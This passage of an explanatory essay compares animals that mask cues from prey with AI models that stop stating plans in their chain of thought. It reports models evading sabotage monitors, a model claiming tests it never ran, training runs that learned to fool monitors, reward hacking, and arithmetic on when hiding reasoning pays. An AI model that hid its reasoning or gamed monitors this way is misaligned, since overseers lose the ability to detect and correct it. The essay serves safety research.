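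The 22% success rate counts as failures both the attempts in which Mythos 5.1 failed at the side task and those that the monitor caught. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in only about half of its attempts in that setting, so the monitor missed more than two-fifths of the completed sabotage. Like Astra, Mythos 5.1 managed these tasks with very little written reasoning.

Anthropic also looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down, using a tool that translates activations into plain language. It applied the tool to conversations that its monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. In one case, the model claimed that its new game strategy had won in test runs, although the model had run no tests, and the translated activations described the claim as made up. In other cases, they suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason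 about whether to take it. The decision would have looked open to a monitor that read only the written reasoning. Anthropic considers these findings consistent with those from earlier models and not a sign of significant misalignment.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, as Davies and Bearman quote it, calls monitoring the model "more challenging compared to past models". It also describes the chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". At equal lengths of reasoning, Argon's controllability is no higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Cheng is right that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, that comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, and high controllability didn't begin with Astra. Nobody would have known this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

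Davies and Bearman caution against comparing the three companies closely, because each uses its own tests and definitions. Most of the tests are also private, so outsiders have trouble checking the results. Monitoring Astra from outside the company could also be difficult. The UK AI Security Institute found that the interface for users didn't always supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

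OpenAI released Astra with monitoring on all of its tool use and said it would accept further losses only up to a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model behaves well outside its training. It is looking into monitors that read activations and into training that makes reasoning more informative. Davies and Bearman are less hopeful. OpenAI released the model despite much criticism of its disclosure, so they think concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

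## When agents mask a cue, and how far the animal cases carry over

The table compares the main cases so far in which an agent hides or weakens a cue. It leaves out tentacled snakes and redstarts, which set off their prey's alarm on purpose. The puff adder counts as the agent because its predators are trying to detect it.

| Agent | Cue | Detector | Why the agent produces the cue | How the cue gets weaker | What this costs the agent | Did it arise because it hides the cue? |
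|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback whale | Growing image | Anchovy | It has to approach its prey | It opens its mouth late | Extra energy, precise timing | Body shape, probably not; timing, perhaps |
| Sailfish | Growing image | Schooling fish | It has to approach its prey | Narrow bill in front of a wide body | Not measured | Untested |
| Seahorse | Moving water | Copepod | Its head pushes water | Small mouth on a long snout | Not measured | Possibly |
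| Zebrafish, young clownfish | Moving water | Copepod | Its head pushes water | Suction cancels the bow wave | Slow, closely coordinated approach | Unclear, since suction also captures prey |
| Broadclub cuttlefish | Growing image | Crab | It has to approach its prey | Moving stripes | Not measured | Probably |
| Barbastelle | Echolocation calls | Moth | It needs echoes to find prey | Quiet calls | About two-thirds of its detection range | Probably not at first |
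| Pirate perch | Scent | Treefrogs, beetles | Body chemistry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Puff adder | Scent | Dogs, meerkats | Body chemistry | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
| OpenAI's coding agent, trained against a monitor | Plans stated in its reasoning | Language model | Writing helps it plan | It stops stating its plans | None obvious, since it still cheats | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plans stated in its reasoning | Language model | Writing helps with long problems | It writes less, and less openly | Little on short tasks, but it can't hide long reasoning | Unknown |

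Researchers have quantified the disadvantages of masking a cue for only a few of the animals, and they haven't shown conclusively that any of them evolved its disguise to hide the cue. The coding agent is the clearest case, because OpenAI applied the pressure itself and measured the result.

### When masking pays

Masking can spread because it benefits the agent. Let Δ*s* be the amount by which masking raises the agent's chance of success, *V* the value of a success and *c* the cost in performance. Masking pays when

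$$\Delta s \times V > c$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predator succeeds in 20% of its attacks and gets 100 units of energy from each catch. A stealthier approach uses 10 more units per attack. If it raises the success rate to 35%, the predator gains an average of 15 units per attack, which is more than the extra energy it uses. If the prey can also smell the predator, stealth might raise the success rate only to 25%, and the average gain of 5 units would no longer cover the extra 10. A second cue can therefore protect the first by giving the predator less reason to hide it.

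An agent can benefit from hiding a cue even if hiding makes it worse at the harmful act. The benefit is larger when the monitor is better at catching agents that don't hide. Suppose that an AI agent completes a cheat in 80% of attempts when it reasons openly, and a monitor catches 95% of the completed cheats. The agent then cheats undetected in 4% of attempts. If it writes no reasoning down, it completes only 50%, but the monitor catches just 40% of those, so it cheats undetected in 30% of attempts. If the monitor caught only 20% of open cheats, the agent would cheat undetected in 64% of attempts by reasoning openly and in at most 50% by writing no reasoning down.

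How much an agent loses by masking a cue also depends on whether it can mask the cue only when it needs to. A seahorse has the same snout all day, but a cuttlefish shows its stripes only near the end of a hunt. Suppose the silent agent loses 1 unit on every task where it writes nothing, and a successful cheat is worth 100. Silence is then worth 26 units whenever the agent cheats. If it has a chance to cheat on one task in 100, staying silent on all of them would lose 100 units to gain 26. Staying silent only when it cheats would lose 1 unit for the same gain. This is a good reason to track controllability, since a model that can shape its reasoning at will can mask it only on the tasks where it cheats.

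### Running for life or for dinner

Dawkins and Krebs (1979) argued in *Arms races between and within species* that a lineage under stronger selection may evolve faster than its opponent, and called this the life-dinner principle. In their example, which Wiktionary's entry *life-dinner principle* traces to Aesop, a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In the masking condition, *V* is just one meal for the predator, so a disguise with significant drawbacks may not spread among predators. If the principle is right, prey should usually be ahead in the arms race, and the cues they use to detect predators should stay fairly reliable.

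But a single encounter is a poor guide to selection over a lifetime. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) models *N*ᵧ predators that each make *a* attacks per year on *N*ₓ prey and succeed in a share *p* of these attacks. Each prey animal dies at a rate of μₓ + *apN*ᵧ/*N*ₓ, where μₓ covers every cause except this predator. Each predator dies at a rate of μᵧ + *b*/(*ap*), where *b*/(*ap*) is the rate of death from hunger and *b* measures how sensitive the predator is to failed hunts.

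They measured the strength of selection as the proportional gain in lifespan when *p* shifts slightly in an animal's favour. Their condition for stronger selection on the prey can be rearranged as

$$\frac{apN_y/N_x}{\mu_x + apN_y/N_x} > \frac{b/(ap)}{\mu_y + b/(ap)}$$

The left side is the share of prey deaths that this predator causes, and the right side is the share of predator deaths that hunger causes. Suppose each predator attacks 100 times a year and catches prey 20 times, other causes kill both species at a rate of 0.2 per year, and *b* is 4. Hunger then causes half of the predators' deaths. With 50 prey per predator, predation causes two-thirds of prey deaths, so selection is stronger on the prey. With 200 prey per predator, predation causes one-third of prey deaths, so selection is stronger on the predators.

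Prey usually outnumber their predators, often greatly, so the rare enemy effect can easily outweigh the life-dinner principle. In a second model, where both species evolve to run faster, attacks could come to succeed nearly every time if prey greatly outnumbered predators, but under no conditions did they come to fail nearly every time. McLean and colleagues also cite studies of food webs in which traits for catching food typically evolved faster than traits for avoiding being eaten. Their own models leave out the drawbacks of running faster and changes in population size, so they show that the principle can fail but not how often.

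McLean and colleagues also review earlier objections. Brodie and Brodie argued that predators may evolve little in response to their prey unless the prey are dangerous, and that strong selection can use up the inherited variation that prey need to keep evolving. Abrams pointed out that better defences can make prey more numerous, which gives predators more chances to attack and may offset their lower success rate. Humphreys and Ruxton showed that predators may call off attacks to avoid injury, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the prey are ahead.

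The pressure on an AI agent in training depends on how much the developer rewards success and penalizes getting caught, not on the risk of losing its life or a meal. The life-dinner principle therefore gives no reason to expect AI agents to fall behind their monitors.

### Selection or training on the cue

Selection can produce what looks like deliberate deception in organisms that cannot plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from the work of Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they cope with frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication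 rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and half of the survivors would replicate faster in the normal environment. Repeating the test would have made it harder for such organisms to pass. One that performs a task half of the time passes ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 tries, but one that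 performs it 1% of the time still passes all ten about 90% of the time.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a forum post, uses the case to argue that looking for deceptive thoughts can miss deception, since the organisms had no thoughts to find. Ofria succeeded when he measured the behaviour he cared about where it occurred, so the organisms had nothing to gain from passing a test.

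Training a language model on a cue can have a similar effect. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics, and translating theorems into a formal language. Each kind of task had a loophole. The researchers rewarded the model when a monitor of similar size read its reasoning and judged it honest. On the programming tasks, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating, so a developer who had stopped checking after 400 steps would have thought that the method worked.

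A low score from a monitor used in training can even be unrelated to how often the model cheats. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing in the answer to a visible test. This cheat needs no real reasoning, so a cheating model can have its answer ready from the start. Two monitors cut off the reasoning early, made the model answer at that point and checked whether that answer matched its final one. The researchers penalised early matches.

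They ran the training three times with each of these monitors, changing only the random seed. The median score fell to zero in all six runs, but the models cheated in 9% to 94% of their answers, depending on the run. The cheating models had filled the start of their reasoning with generic planning, which delayed the cheat until after the cut. A humpback gains a similar advantage by keeping its mouth shut until the anchovies have too little time to flee.

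A third monitor, a linear probe, failed because of where it read the text. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training it read a later point. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, while the trained models cheated on 95 to 97% of tasks. Zhou and Tao found this out only because they also ran each program on hidden tests, just as Ofria had to measure replication outside his test environment.

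### By-products of skill or design

Masking a cue doesn't have to benefit the predator if it is a by-product of another trait. The humpback's size probably evolved for reasons unrelated to anchovies, and the brown long-eared bat's quiet calls probably evolved for reasons unrelated to moths' ears. As evidence for the bat's case, de Framond and colleagues note that it flies slowly and manoeuvrably, which helps it pick insects off plants but hinders it when it chases them in the open.

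Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody penalises it. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded only task performance, the monitor's accuracy still fell sharply on the mathematics and theorem tasks. The model wrote what looked like honest reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then exploited a flaw in the scoring, such as the mathematics scoring program's acceptance of any negative number. Astra's shorter reasoning may also be a by-product of the model being able to do more without writing.

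The distinction between masking a cue as a by-product and being trained on the cue isn't always clear. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only on outputs can make reasoning look safe. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may, as a by-product, carry the habit over to its reasoning. Second, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning before it. In the second case, the reward depends indirectly on the cue, even though the scoring software never reads the reasoning.

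*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but less so when the model was allowed longer responses during training. Models were also easier to monitor on easier problems. The result about response length doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is usually more informative, because OpenAI's finding concerns the length of the reasoning that a monitor reads rather than the limit on length during training.

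### Planning by an agent that knows it is watched

None of the animal cases requires the agent to know it is being watched. Some AI models do know, because they are told or work it out. In one test, Astra wrote less when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning.

In another test, Astra was instructed to hide its sabotage. It connected a model to a server that nobody was monitoring and described the change as a permitted, limited test, while continuing with genuine work. A monitor designed for these tasks read the full record and did not flag the change as suspicious. This shows that Astra can choose a misleading description to suit the situation, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

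OpenAI also measures what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI uses another model to search the chain of thought for such reasoning. Astra's rate was higher than its predecessor's in some tests and lower in others. OpenAI warns that this kind of reasoning may not stay visible.

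Behaving differently under test isn't enough to show planning, because Ofria's organisms did that too. A better test would be to tell an agent about a monitor that played no part in its training. If the agent immediately hid the cue this monitor reads, it would need to have worked out how the monitor could catch it. Masking that is a habit from training should change little with the description of the monitor, and masking that is a by-product should appear even when the agent believes nobody is watching.

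### What overseers can do that prey cannot

AI developers choose what to reward, whereas prey cannot choose what makes a predator successful, so training is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection. OpenAI has committed not to train directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models, although it later found that it had accidentally done so.

Developers can also reward agents for making the cue easier to read. In the experiments with three kinds of task, Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's answer more predictable. The monitor's approval was still part of the reward, but the model stopped cheating on the programming tasks and never started cheating on the mathematics tasks. It still cheated on the theorem tasks, but less.

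Choosing the reward doesn't guarantee the result. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that used digital evolution to repair a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so the program made the routine always return an empty list, which counted as sorted.

Overseers can stop an agent before it causes more harm. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra alerts people who can halt its work, and the company paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. Overseers can also replace a detector at any time, whereas a moth has the same ears for life. One option is to have a copy of the agent monitor it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor fails. It may be unable to tell from the reasoning what the agent will do, or it may not recognise that the action is harmful. A copy avoids the first problem because it produces the same answers from the same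 reasoning, but it may make the second worse if it shares the agent's reasons for hiding the harm.

### What makes AI agents harder to watch

Unlike a bat, which doesn't know how a moth's ear works, an AI agent may have read how its monitor works. Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge by training a 120-billion-parameter model with the reward for predictable answers. Without an explanation of the reward, the model wrote its answer at least twice in 3.8% of its chains of thought. When they trained it with one added sentence saying that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, this rose to 55.1%. The repetition didn't hide anything, and a judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases.

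AI agents also change much faster than predators. By one estimate, prey may need around 200 generations to respond to an introduced predator, whereas OpenAI's measure of controllability almost quadrupled from one model to the next. Agents can also change quickly within a single training run. In six of Zhou and Tao's nine monitored runs, cheating became dominant between steps 28 and 96. Developers can then run many copies of the finished model, so a way of evading the monitor can appear in every copy at once.

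A prey species can survive even if its alarm sometimes fails. A humpback can swallow a large part of a school of anchovies, and the survivors still breed. But some AI failures could do harm that nobody could absorb or reverse. If a monitor catches 95% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent, it has only a 0.6% chance of catching 100 in a row.

Natural selection also corrects an animal's alarm without anyone having to notice its mistakes, because animals that miss too many attacks leave fewer offspring. A language model monitoring for sabotage stays in use after a miss until someone finds the sabotage another way. An animal's hit rate is therefore evidence that its alarm has been good enough in the past, but an AI monitor that has raised no alarms for a long time may have missed sabotage that nobody has found.

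### An experiment that could settle more

Each study so far has varied only some of the relevant factors. Anwar and colleagues varied the training pressure but used one monitor in their main experiments, while Zhou and Tao compared monitors on one kind of task. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues varied the agent's size and the monitor's computation, but they didn't train agents to evade the monitor. A more decisive experiment would vary the agent's need for the cue, the training pressure on the agent and the monitor's strength, all on the same tasks.

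Need is the hardest of these to vary on its own. An agent needs to write more on hard problems, but difficulty can also affect monitorability in other ways. OpenAI's sabotage tests suggest a solution. They give Astra the same harmful task with or without step-by-step instructions, so the harm stays the same while an agent with instructions has less to work out in writing.

For exposure, researchers could start from one model and train it in four ways:

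- reward for the task alone;
- the same reward, with a penalty when a monitor objects to the reasoning;
- the same reward, with a penalty when a monitor objects to the output;
- the reasoning penalty, combined with a reward for informative reasoning.

Crossing these with the two levels of need gives eight groups. Zhou and Tao note that with three training runs in each of two groups, even a perfect split between the groups would arise by chance 10% of the time. Four runs per group would reduce this to 3% and require 32 agents. Monitors of several sizes could read the same records, so testing more monitors would require no extra agents.

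Researchers should use hidden tests or checks on the system to establish whether harm occurred, since a monitor's own score can't show this. They would use harmless runs to set each monitor's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. About 10,000 such runs would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%.

The main result should be the hit rate on agents that weren't used to design the monitor, including some from other model families. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on familiar agents may give far more on new ones. Thresholds can also fail in the other direction, as when a deception probe's threshold stopped catching lies. Researchers should report the false alarm rate at the old threshold, then reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms on the new agents before comparing hit rates.

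Comparing the hit rate with the agents' success at the harmful task matters most, because it would show whether the chain of thought is an index for that kind of harm. If the hit rate fell, stronger monitors would recover the lost hits only if the evidence was still in the text.

The same data could help show why agents mask a cue. If the hit rate fell when agents were trained on the task reward alone, that would suggest masking is a by-product of learning the task, while a fall only after a penalty was added would suggest training on the cue. To look for planning, researchers could tell half of the agents about a new monitor just before the test. They would also need some runs in which nobody asks the agent to do harm or hide it, because assigning the harmful task tests only whether the agent can evade the monitor.
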